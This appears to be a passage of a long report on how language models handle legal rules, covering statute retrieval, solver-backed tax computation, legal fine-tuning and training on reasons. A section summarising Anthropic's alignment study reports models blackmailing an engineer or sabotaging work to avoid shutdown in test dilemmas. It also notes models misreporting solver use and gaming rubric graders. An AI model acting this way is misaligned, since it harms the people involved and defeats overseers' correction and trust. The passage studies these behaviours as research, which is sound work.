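The best system in the table, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), comes from Stanford's RegLab. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, explain that it represents a legal code in roughly the way law students learn to read one. It splits the code into provisions and attaches to each one its headings, the definitions of its terms, the provisions it refers to and any editorial notes. A model then reads each provision with this context and decides whether it is relevant, and the system organises the results into a report. An ordinary search might find a section on what "employers" must pay but miss a definition many pages earlier that excludes small farms. STARA is built to attach that definition before the model sees the section.

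According to the Department's survey, STARA wrongly answered yes 181 times. Afane and colleagues read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases and the Department's lawyers had missed the provision. After these corrections, STARA's accuracy was 92%. This figure isn't comparable with the others in the table, because the researchers corrected the answer key only for STARA, which some of them had helped to build. Still, corrections would probably have raised Westlaw AI's accuracy only slightly. On three questions that the researchers checked for every system, 7 of STARA's 9 apparently wrong yes answers were correct, compared with 5 of Westlaw AI's 47.

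Most of STARA's remaining false alarms were reasoning errors. Michigan, for example, lets its unemployment agency share information with the federal department that runs food stamps, and STARA wrongly treated this as a power to deduct food stamp debts. In other cases the question was unclear. Michigan's code still contains a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and nobody had specified whether an expired rule should count.

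San Francisco used STARA to find the reports its laws required, but people who knew the city's work had to judge whether each report was still needed. The system searched about 16 million words of city law and found 528 reports that officials had to produce. The City Attorney's office then asked city departments which were obsolete, and proposed deleting or merging 36% of the requirements the city could amend. One was for a report every two years on newspaper racks, which have nearly disappeared from the streets.

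Retrieval could also supply a rule's purpose, if the collection includes documents that state it. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) looked at a related idea, having GPT-4 explain a statutory term using passages in which courts had discussed it. A system that found the right committee report could probably state what a rule is for, and structured policy records would make that search easier. This would help with the first level of policy understanding, reciting a purpose, and give the model a purpose to apply at the second. But the tests above measured whether systems found and stated the law correctly, so they don't show whether retrieval makes models better at applying a purpose.

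### Turning tax law into a program

With retrieval, the model still does the reasoning, but in a logic-based system it only translates text into formal logic, and a separate program called a solver works out the result. Most of the research uses tax law and a dataset called the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), published in 2020. SARA contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. In 276 of the cases the question is whether a section applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes.

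People also translated every section and case into Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and asks questions about them. According to *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), the Prolog solver got every answer right, while early machine-learning systems did poorly. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) attributes the poor results to the task being far too complex for the small amount of training data.

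Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, found that GPT-3 beat all earlier published results on SARA, although its knowledge of the real tax statutes was imperfect. It also performed poorly on straightforward questions about short, made-up statutes, which it couldn't have memorized.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) combined newer models with the solver and tested them on the 100 cases that ask for an amount.

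1. The model receives the statutes, the facts about a taxpayer and the question of how much that person owes.
2. It writes a Prolog program with the relevant rules and facts.
3. The solver runs the program for up to ten seconds.
4. If the program produces an amount, that is the answer. If it fails, the system declines to answer and the taxpayer goes to a professional.

In an easier version, people have already translated the statutes and the model translates only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples.

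The researchers also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. A taxpayer who overpays loses the excess, and one who underpays owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. Each refusal costs $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
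| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3 answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 translates only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5 got more cases right by answering directly than by writing the whole program, but its direct answers cost more than twice as much because a confident wrong answer can cost thousands of dollars, while a program that crashes costs $270. Requiring two attempts to agree removed three wrong answers but did not lower the overall cost, because it added five refusals and the errors it removed cost almost nothing under the formula.

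The $15.78 figure is a little too low because it leaves out the work of translating the statutes by hand and counts small underpayments as costing nothing. These averages are also much less certain than the counts of right answers, because a few large errors dominate them.

Some of the direct answers may have come from memory, because SARA has been public for years. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Reasoners or Translators?* Several newer models were good at picking out the original wording of a SARA case from close paraphrases. When the researchers changed numbers in both the statutes and the cases, GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving arithmetic fell from 98% to 73%. With the solver, it stayed at 95%.

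However, the comparison favours the solver. People had written its rules in Prolog, and the researchers had made sure that the Prolog contained the new numbers, so a model using the solver never had to read the changed statute, while a model answering directly did. The solver raised GPT-4o's share of exactly correct tax amounts from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83%, and it made every model less accurate on the yes-or-no questions overall.

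### Perfect scores on tax returns

In the newest system, described in *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), models rather than people write the rules as code. The models translated American tax forms and their official instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines.

1. A conventional program lists every box on the form.
2. The model writes a small function for each box that it has to calculate, based on the instructions.
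3. The system runs these functions on tax returns with known answers and compares the results box by box.
4. Where a box is wrong, the model rewrites that function, and the system runs the returns again.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on 51 new returns that accountants prepared.

GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right without a program and 66% when it could also search the web. With its first translation, it got 95% right, and after the repairs it got every return right. Weaker models gained less. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 85% with box-by-box repair and 95% with ordinary debugging, while a small Qwen model got no returns right with any method.

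A perfect score on 51 returns doesn't show that the program is right for every taxpayer. The returns ran only about 73% of the program's branches, so a rule for an unusual situation could be wrong without affecting the score. In a separate check, the researchers compared 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions and tried to prove that each pair always gave the same result. Seven pairs differed, six because of errors by Claude and one because the reference program gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

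Han and colleagues chose tax forms over statutes because forms need much less interpretation. Officials have already turned the law into instructions for ordinary taxpayers, so most of the legal reasoning is done before the system starts. One of the system's functions limits the deduction for state and local taxes to $40,000, then lowers the limit by 30% of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct up to $25,000. The function doesn't include Congress's reason for limiting the deduction.

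### Where computation ends

Some governments write their own laws as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces this practice, often called "rules as code", to a New Zealand programme in 2018. It also reports that the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. Catala places each piece of code next to the statutory text it implements, so a lawyer can check one against the other. A lawyer and a programmer usually write the code together.

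Suppose a rule gives a family $200 a month for each child, less 10% of the family's monthly income above $2,000. For a family with two children and a monthly income of $2,600, such code can calculate the payment as $400 − $60 = $340.

Even this rule leaves the programmer some choices. If the code simply subtracts 10% of the difference between income and $2,000, a family earning $1,000 gets $500, because subtracting a negative number adds to the benefit. The word "above" rules that out. A family with two children and an income of $7,000 would get −$100, and the rule doesn't say whether it owes the state money. Presumably not, since the aim is to support families. With *n* children and income *y*, the code should therefore be:

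benefit = max(0, 200*n* − 0.1 × max(0, *y* − 2,000))

Suppose one of the two children spends half of each week with the other parent. The family's payment depends on how that child is counted.

| How the child counts | Payment |
|---|---|
| As a whole child | $400 − $60 = $340 |
| As half a child | $300 − $60 = $240 |
| Not at all | $200 − $60 = $140 |

A solver can calculate all three amounts but can't choose among them. The purpose of the benefit might help with that choice. If it is meant to pay for food, counting half a child in each home makes sense, because each home provides only some of the child's meals. If it is meant to help with rent, counting a whole child in each makes more sense, because the child needs a bed in both. But the state would then pay twice for one child, which the legislature may not have wanted either. Legislators could count a child only in the home where the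 child spends most nights, though they would still need a rule for children who split their nights evenly.

#### Letting a model fill in the vague terms

A system can combine the two methods by leaving vague terms blank in the code and having a model fill them in. Boven, Behnke and Graus did this in *Machina Pauliana* (2026) for a Dutch law that can undo certain transactions a debtor made before going bankrupt. For example, a director who lent money to a company might take the company car as repayment months before the company fails, leaving less for its other creditors. The researchers wrote the structure of the law in Catala by hand. Models then read the facts and relevant past judgments, and decided whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether those involved knew or should have known that it would.

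The system reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model. Giving the models past judgments barely changed the scores. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same judgment for opposite conclusions, because one treated the two cases as alike and the other distinguished them. The sample was tiny, and most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting ones, so the system might do better on routine cases. But the errors show that the verdict can be wrong even when the code is right, because the outcome depends on how vague terms are interpreted.

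The code did catch one kind of mistake. A model's output placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the parties knew of the harm. The code compared the dates and rejected the presumption.

#### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Ordinary legal reading relies on background knowledge that a logic solver lacks. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examined statements about confidentiality agreements that earlier annotators had labelled by normal legal reading. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most readers would conclude that this can include spoken information, but under strict logic that follows only with the added premise that speech is a way of disclosing information. When the researchers relabelled a set of these statements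 by strict logic, 71 that had counted as following from the contract no longer did.

Models tend to add assumptions that the text doesn't justify. Some have also presented answers as the solver's result without carrying out the logic. A system that claims to use formal logic should therefore run the solver and let users see the premises it used.

### Whether code loses a rule's purpose

Critics can argue that writing a statute as code fixes one reading of the text and discards the purpose a judge would use to reconsider that reading. The reading may also be hard to notice in the code. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, then used a solver to search for cases where the trees gave different results. Among pairs of trees similar enough to compare properly, about half gave different results in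 at least one case.

One disagreement concerned the EU's AI Act, which restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data such as their faces. Four models' trees allowed police to use such a system because they treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while four others banned it because they applied the exception only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil society groups also read the wording differently, but each tree gives a yes or no without indicating that the answer depends on a contested reading.

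This supports the first half of the objection, that code commits to one reading. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because the models received only the provisions and not the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law. Repeating the experiment with the recitals would show whether including purposes makes the trees more similar.

Code can keep some of what the critics fear losing. Catala lets a programmer write a general rule and then add exceptions, as legislators usually do in statutes. But this works only for exceptions that someone foresaw. A programmer could exempt passengers waiting for a train from Fuller's ban on sleeping in the railway station. But the man with the blanket could then avoid the fine by buying a ticket for a morning train.

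Another option is to include the question "Would this defeat the rule's purpose?" in the code as a blank that a person or a model must fill in. A third option is to encode reasons instead of rules. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the philosopher John Horty's approach, which represents law as reasons ranked by priority. In a park, quiet might outrank a driver's convenience, and saving a life might outrank quiet, so an ambulance could enter even if no rule mentions ambulances. That would put some policy into the program, though someone would still have to rank the reasons, and the right ranking can change with the facts.

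*Closing the Loop* proposes encoding rules, in the expectation that encoded rules will be more suitable for training language models. Its design extends Catala with ways to express duties and time, and adds a small trusted program that doesn't depend on the language model. Models can already write some Catala. In an experiment the paper cites, 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were valid Catala code, but valid code can still misstate the law.

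That is difficult to check for because the code is usually compared with another program. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another coding project. Agreement with the official simulator shows that the code follows the administration's practice, but if the administration has misread the statute, both programs will be wrong.

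### Changing the model itself

The systems so far add parts around a language model without changing its internal design. A more ambitious design could build similar parts into the model, such as a separate module for rules, a memory for precedents, or an input that represents a statute as a graph of linked provisions. Boven and colleagues describe an early mixed design, Split-Up, a 1995 system for Australian family law that used rules for some subtasks and neural networks trained on past judgments for others. The networks couldn't explain their conclusions, so the system needed a separate structure to supply arguments.

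A graph or memory of precedents inside the model would have to outperform the external tools that already do these jobs. STARA's links between provisions and their definitions work much like a graph, and users can inspect them. Boven and colleagues' collection of judgments is a memory of precedents, and it barely changed their scores. Storing the same judgments inside the model would make them harder to check or update, and wouldn't obviously help the model decide which precedent is relevant.

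The stronger case is for a world model, a component that predicts what would happen if people acted in a certain way. Retrieval and logic can't easily make such predictions. A solver can calculate the immediate effect of an amendment, and Jurayj and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use coded statutes to see how a proposal would change tax revenue. In the invented benefit, raising the 10% deduction to 20% cuts the family's payment from $340 to $280, and a program could repeat the calculation for every household in the country. This would help with weighing policies by showing who loses and by how much. But the calculation assumes that everyone's income stays the same. A parent who keeps less of each extra dollar may choose to work fewer hours. The statute doesn't contain that information, so a world model would have to predict the change from evidence about how people behave.

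## Training on reasons, practice and feedback instead of raw legal text

Search tools and solvers don't change the model itself, so any understanding of policy it has still comes from training. Developers still train legal models on legal text, but they now also use worked answers and graded practice tasks. Practice has made models much better at long legal tasks, though apparently more by improving how they work through documents than their judgment. Teaching the reasons behind rules looks more promising for policy understanding, but the best evidence for it comes from an AI company's rules for its own models.

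### What predicting the next word rewards

Pretraining splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to minimise

−Σ log *p*(next token | earlier tokens)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the training text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the total. If it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. A model therefore does well by expecting whatever people wrote.

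Some of what people wrote is bad law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation on trains, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* it rejected segregation in schools. The formula rewards a model equally for predicting a sentence of *Plessy* and an equally predictable sentence of *Brown*, because it has no term for whether an opinion is sound or still in force. A model can still learn that *Plessy* is discredited, since thousands of later documents mention this and knowing it helps to predict them. But if a court overruled a minor decision about drainage rights, perhaps only one document mentions it.

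Following a judge's argument helps a model predict whether the opinion ends in "affirmed" or "reversed", but few tokens in legal text depend on this kind of understanding. Suppose that in an opinion of 5,000 tokens, only the word "reversed" requires a grasp of the policy at stake. Raising its probability from 50% to 90% reduces the total loss by about 0.6 nats. If the model also gets slightly better at citation formats and stock phrases, reducing the loss on each of the other tokens by 0.001 nats, the total falls by another 5. Real opinions have more than one word that depends on policy, but understanding policy still reduces the pretraining loss much less than fluency does.

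### More legal text

The obvious way to make a legal model is to continue pretraining a general model on legal text. The best-known early attempt was SaulLM-7B, which Pierre Colombo and colleagues released in March 2024. They trained Mistral 7B, a small general model, on about 30 billion tokens of English-language legal text, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. It scored 0.61 on a cleaned-up version of LegalBench, about 11% higher in relative terms than the best similar open model.

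SaulLM-7B improved at spotting issues, recalling rules and interpreting text, but it did worse than Mistral's own chat model on questions about legal conclusions. Its developers thought these questions depended more on deduction than on legal knowledge, so they suggested adding mathematics to the training data. Larger versions, trained on 540 billion tokens of legal text, followed in July 2024.

General models have since overtaken it. The best now scores 88.56% on the standard version of LegalBench, and the differences between the two versions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

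Legal training can still improve a newer model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a general model that anyone can download. The company filtered and rephrased the training text, then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as legal research. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Best of three general models |
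|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Harvey's tasks, with partial credit | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

GPT-5.4, the third general model in this comparison, led on none of these tests. The legal training made an older free model about as good at law as a leading general one, but somewhat worse at coding. Newer general models have already replaced the ones in the table. The largest gain was on Harvey's tasks, which involve working through a client's file. This fits the idea that practice helped more than text but doesn't prove it, because Thomson's training included both.

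### Worked reasoning

Fine-tuning on worked reasoning keeps the pretraining formula but changes the text.

1. The developer collects legal questions with known answers.
2. A lawyer or a stronger model writes out the reasoning that leads to each answer.
3. The developer discards examples that reach the wrong answer.
4. The model trains on the rest, learning to predict the reasoning token by token.

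Training a model on reasoning from a stronger model is called distillation. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Legal-R1, an open legal model, on Chinese and English reasoning collected from DeepSeek-R1. They compared 12 models on 17 tasks, and Legal-R1 was competitive across a range of them. DeepSeek-R1 had a clear advantage in Chinese, but OpenAI's o1 did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 in English.

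The tasks and the errors are more informative than the ranking. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe them in an earlier version of the study, which covered nine models but not Legal-R1. The Chinese tasks included predicting the judgment for each of several defendants and finding the points on which the two sides disagreed. The English ones included questions about judges' ethics in New York and the SARA tax cases. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 scored below 80% on seven of the ten Chinese tasks and on two of the seven English ones. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes came partly from missing or outdated law, misunderstood legal issues and invented facts.

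These mistakes matter for distillation because a model trained on another model's reasoning may also learn the outdated law in it. Discarding examples with wrong answers leaves in any errors that didn't change the answer. In *LRAS*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) object more generally to legal models that rely on memorised knowledge, because such models often fail to recognise the limits of what they know. Their method trains models to search for the law while reasoning. This should help with outdated statutes, but a model that finds the current statute may still misunderstand its purpose.

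### Practice with graded answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning. The model attempts each task several times and learns from its better attempts. If the task has a checkable answer, such as the amount of tax due, a program can score it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A report on a company's contracts has no single right answer, so developers have another model check it against an expert's rubric.

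Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes this method in detail. Harvey began with the open model Kimi K3 and built about 1,750 practice tasks. Each task has a short request from an imaginary law firm partner, a client's file and a rubric with 50 criteria on average.

1. The model attempts the same task eight times, searching the file and writing the documents.
2. A grading model checks each attempt against the rubric.
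3. The system compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The main part of the reward has the form

reward = *a* × (share of criteria met) + *b* × (legal issues solved) + bonus for a perfect score

where *a* and *b* are weights. The bonus makes up for a weakness of the share of criteria. If a report already meets 49 of 50 criteria, meeting the last one raises the share by only two percentage points, though it turns a failed task into a passed one. A further small term favours shorter documents.

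Suppose four attempts at a task score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best attempt gets a weight of +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the other two get zero. If all four had scored 0.9, the model would have learned nothing from the task. A practice task is therefore useful only if the model does better on some attempts than on others.

Tenet completed almost twice as many of Harvey's private tasks as Kimi K3, raising the all-pass rate by nine percentage points. It gained two points on a separate set of contract tasks and also improved on two outside legal-agent tests that it hadn't trained on. But on the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, its score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

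The details suggest that the model mainly learned better working habits. Harvey attributes Tenet's gains to more detailed answers and better citations. In a related project, Harvey had a model direct a group of helper models through the files of a company for sale. Reinforcement learning raised the share of criteria it met from 29.9% to 63.0% on 50 sets of files it hadn't seen. Harvey also trained a different model for this job on that model's most thorough runs, which raised its score from 46.1% to 60.1%. Most of that gain came from sending out more helpers to read the files, which can uncover more problems without improving the model's understanding of them.

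GLM-Legal, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 12 October 2026, learned from both legal text and practice. Blanco (2026) describes three stages of training in *GLM-Legal Z.ai*. The model first trained on an enlarged collection of legal text, meant to strengthen the links between facts, rules and conclusions. It then used reinforcement learning in tens of thousands of simulated legal assignments. Finally, lawyers judged its work by criteria such as whether it covered every critical issue and whether another team could use the document without editing it, and Z.ai used these criteria in further training.

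One of Z.ai's demonstrations used 40 documents from a dispute. The client had received a report that a project was on time and 60% complete, while internal records showed progress of about 41%. GLM-Legal linked the report and the records to an instruction from management not to disclose the risk, and produced a theory of concealment. Its output also included the caveat that the client would still have to prove the other elements of the claim.

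GLM-Legal's all-pass rate on Harvey's benchmark was 19.2%, compared with 6.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, the general model it came from. LLM Reference's *Legal Agent Benchmark*, a collection of published scores, lists 20.0% for one of Meta's Muse models and 19.6% for Gemini 4 Argon on the first version of the test. So legal training raised a small model's score to roughly that of the best general models.

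Some of that difference could have come without training. Vals AI gives GLM-5.3-Flash 10.42% on the corrected version of the benchmark, which repaired the criteria and the software models use to read and write files. The two versions aren't comparable, but a model's score depends on its tools as well as its skill. Z.ai's figures also don't separate the three stages, so they can't show how much the lawyers' feedback added to the practice.

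Fireworks AI, which helped Harvey train Tenet, tried two methods on an earlier Kimi model, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the model got 15 of 100 tasks completely right. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.863 to 0.886. These results don't show which method worked better, because the first counts only tasks the model got completely right and the second is an average score.

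### Right answers for bad reasons

A reward for the right outcome does not depend on how the model reached it. Suppose a developer trains a model on cases in which a customer slips on a spill in a shop. In every case where the shop was liable, the spill had been there for more than 30 minutes, and in the others it was more recent. The model could learn that a shop is liable if staff had a fair chance to notice the spill and clean it up, or that a shop is liable if the spill is more than 30 minutes old. Either rule gets every training case right and earns the full reward. The rules give different answers when oil has lain for five minutes beside a staffed till, or when a sudden flood has kept staff out of the aisle for an hour.

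Common legal measures have the same gap. Yu and colleagues score predictions of Chinese criminal judgments with a formula from a national competition, which gives a weight of 0.3 to the charge, 0.3 to the article of the criminal code and 0.4 to the sentence. If a developer used this score as a reward, a model that predicted a long sentence because the defendant came from a poor district would get the same reward as one that predicted the same sentence by weighing the harm to the victim. Past judgments may also be biased, and the reward would then favour a model that reproduced the bias.

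Rubrics can do better because an expert can include criteria about the reasoning. For example, PLawBench's criteria exposed weak reasons behind a correct answer about a couple's lottery winnings. But the grader can assess only the written answer. If the rubric gives a point for mentioning why a clause matters to the buyer, the model may learn to add a sentence about the buyer's interests to every answer, whether or not those interests affected the advice. Harvey warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the rubric or the software around them.

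Training could instead use paired cases like those about the watering ban, in which only the rule's purpose changes, and reward the model only when it gets both verdicts right. A stock sentence about purpose would then not be enough to get the reward. But people would have to write many such pairs and agree on the answers, whereas old judgments are already available.

### Giving a model the rules and the reasons

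AI companies also want their models to reason from a general policy, because no set of examples covers every request. In December 2024, OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which it used on its o-series models.

1. A reasoning model receives a request along with OpenAI's safety rules for that kind of request, and reasons about the rules before it answers.
2. Another model, which can also see the rules, scores the results and the system keeps the good ones.
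3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grading model that can see the rules scores new answers.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than the older GPT-4o did, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Usually a model that improves on one of these gets worse at the other. But the method mainly teaches a model to know the rules and check them before answering. A model could learn this without knowing why a rule exists, just as a driver can obey a speed limit without knowing whether it is meant to save lives or fuel.

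*Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models should act, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one puts more emphasis on explaining why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight when aims conflict, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The new version still keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters.

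The constitution also explains why Anthropic prefers judgment to rules in most cases. If a developer trains a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, the model may learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs. Lawyers usually object that a rigid rule gives bad results in the cases it fits badly, while Anthropic worries that training a model on those cases could also change how it behaves elsewhere.

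### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether explaining reasons works better than showing correct behaviour. They were trying to fix a problem seen in Claude 4 and in models from other companies, which had sometimes done serious harm in invented dilemmas to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In one test, an AI agent that reads a company's email learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The agent can blackmail Kyle or accept being wiped. A second test offered a chance to sabotage research, and a third a chance to frame someone for a crime.

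The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each version took the harmful option, on average, across the three tests.

| Training data | Amount of data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
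| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite based on the constitution | Not stated separately | 19% |

For the plain dilemmas, Claude generated about 10,000 examples and another model filtered out any in which the AI made the harmful choice. Training on the rest, which all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test, cut the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception, respect rules and leave important decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethical question openly, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Limiting several of the datasets to 8,000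 examples each gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

The advice data was much less like the tests. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma, typically a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The AI only gives advice and has no tools. To make each example, Claude wrote and revised a request based on part of the constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to that part. Skipping the revision of the request made little difference, but without the final rewrite the trained model made harmful choices 19% of the time. Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas was therefore not enough on its own, because the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal.

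After the advice training, a model in the blackmail test considered five options, including blackmail and raising concerns with management. It accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process. A model without this training acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, but decided that its goal was more important.

#### Whether the improvement carried over

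A model could do well on these tests by learning to recognise them, so the researchers also ran a broader automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like the tests lowered the rate of blackmail and similar acts but did not lower misbehaviour on the separate audits. A developer who trains this way loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

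Anthropic's released models give some further support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large enough set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that models learn facts from ordinary documents in pretraining, and that training on conversations mainly teaches them how to use those facts.

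Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, so the training taught more than memorisation, which is only the first level of understanding. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, even when the training included good examples of such answers.

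#### How far the reasons explain it

The comparison between 15% and 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the AI refused the harmful option in both sets of examples. But the answers with better reasoning also differed in other ways. The instructions used to produce them told the model to defer to people and object openly to unfair rules, so the AI may have proposed other actions besides refusing. In one published example, the AI plans to document an unfair comparison and raise it through the proper channels. A stricter test would keep every action the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length.

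The researchers also say that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that a finite set of tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

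The two statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the simplest kind of alignment training, showing good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests, carried over badly. Their better methods carried over to a few other tests, but those cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet. Lindsey describes what usually happens in practice, while the May results show that carefully written data can produce better outcomes. But Lindsey was writing seven months after those results, at a company that already used these methods on its main models, and would have had little reason to make the statement if they had solved the problem. The May results are therefore best read as a large improvement on particular tests.

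### Trying the method on law

These studies concern a developer's own rules, not statutes. The legal models above, Legal-R1, Thomson, Tenet and GLM-Legal, were all trained on some mixture of text, reasoning and feedback, but their published results don't compare a model trained on verdicts alone with one trained on the same verdicts plus the policy behind them.

The results may not transfer easily to law. Anthropic writes the constitution, so it can say what each part is for, whereas a statute may have several authors who wanted different things. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, but lawyers often disagree about the right verdict in a hard case. The failures may also differ. Claude already knew that blackmail was wrong, and the training changed what it did with that knowledge. A model that wrongly refuses a torn shirt may not have worked out what the returns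 policy was for. If so, it needs to learn what rules are for and to practice applying that knowledge, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest using documents for the knowledge and conversations for the practice.

An experiment could start with four copies of one model and give each the same amount of training.

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | Traffic and housing cases with correct verdicts |
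| Verdicts and policy | The same cases and verdicts, with explanations based on each rule's purpose |
| Verdicts and wording | The same cases and verdicts, with equally long explanations based only on the rule's words |
| Advice | Conversations in which an AI helps a council or a tenant to think about what a rule is for, without deciding any cases |

As with structured records, the researchers should run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal numbers of cases. They could also give half the copies of each kind documents about what traffic and housing laws are for, to find out whether the copies lacked knowledge or practice.

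The test would use pairs of cases from other areas of law, such as fishing and food safety, in which only a rule's purpose changes. If law works like Anthropic's rules, the first copy should improve mainly on traffic and housing cases, while the second and fourth should also improve in the new areas. If the third did as well as the second, longer explanations would be enough to produce the improvement, and the policy in them would have added nothing.

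Training on policy could also make a model too ready to depart from a rule's words. Training a model not to blackmail people carries no similar risk, since it can hardly be too reluctant to do so, but a court usually has to follow clear wording even when it serves the rule's purpose badly. The test therefore also needs cases like the park ordinance whose council considered buses and left them off the list of vehicles allowed in. A model that lets the bus in should fail.

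## Writing clearer rules and telling models how to interpret them

Without changing the model, developers can rewrite a vague rule, tell the model how to interpret it, or explain the rule's purpose. Rewriting rules and telling models how to interpret them both make models agree more often about whether an answer follows a rule. But models can agree on a bad reading, and there is little direct evidence on whether explaining a rule's purpose improves their decisions.

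### A couple locked in a lift

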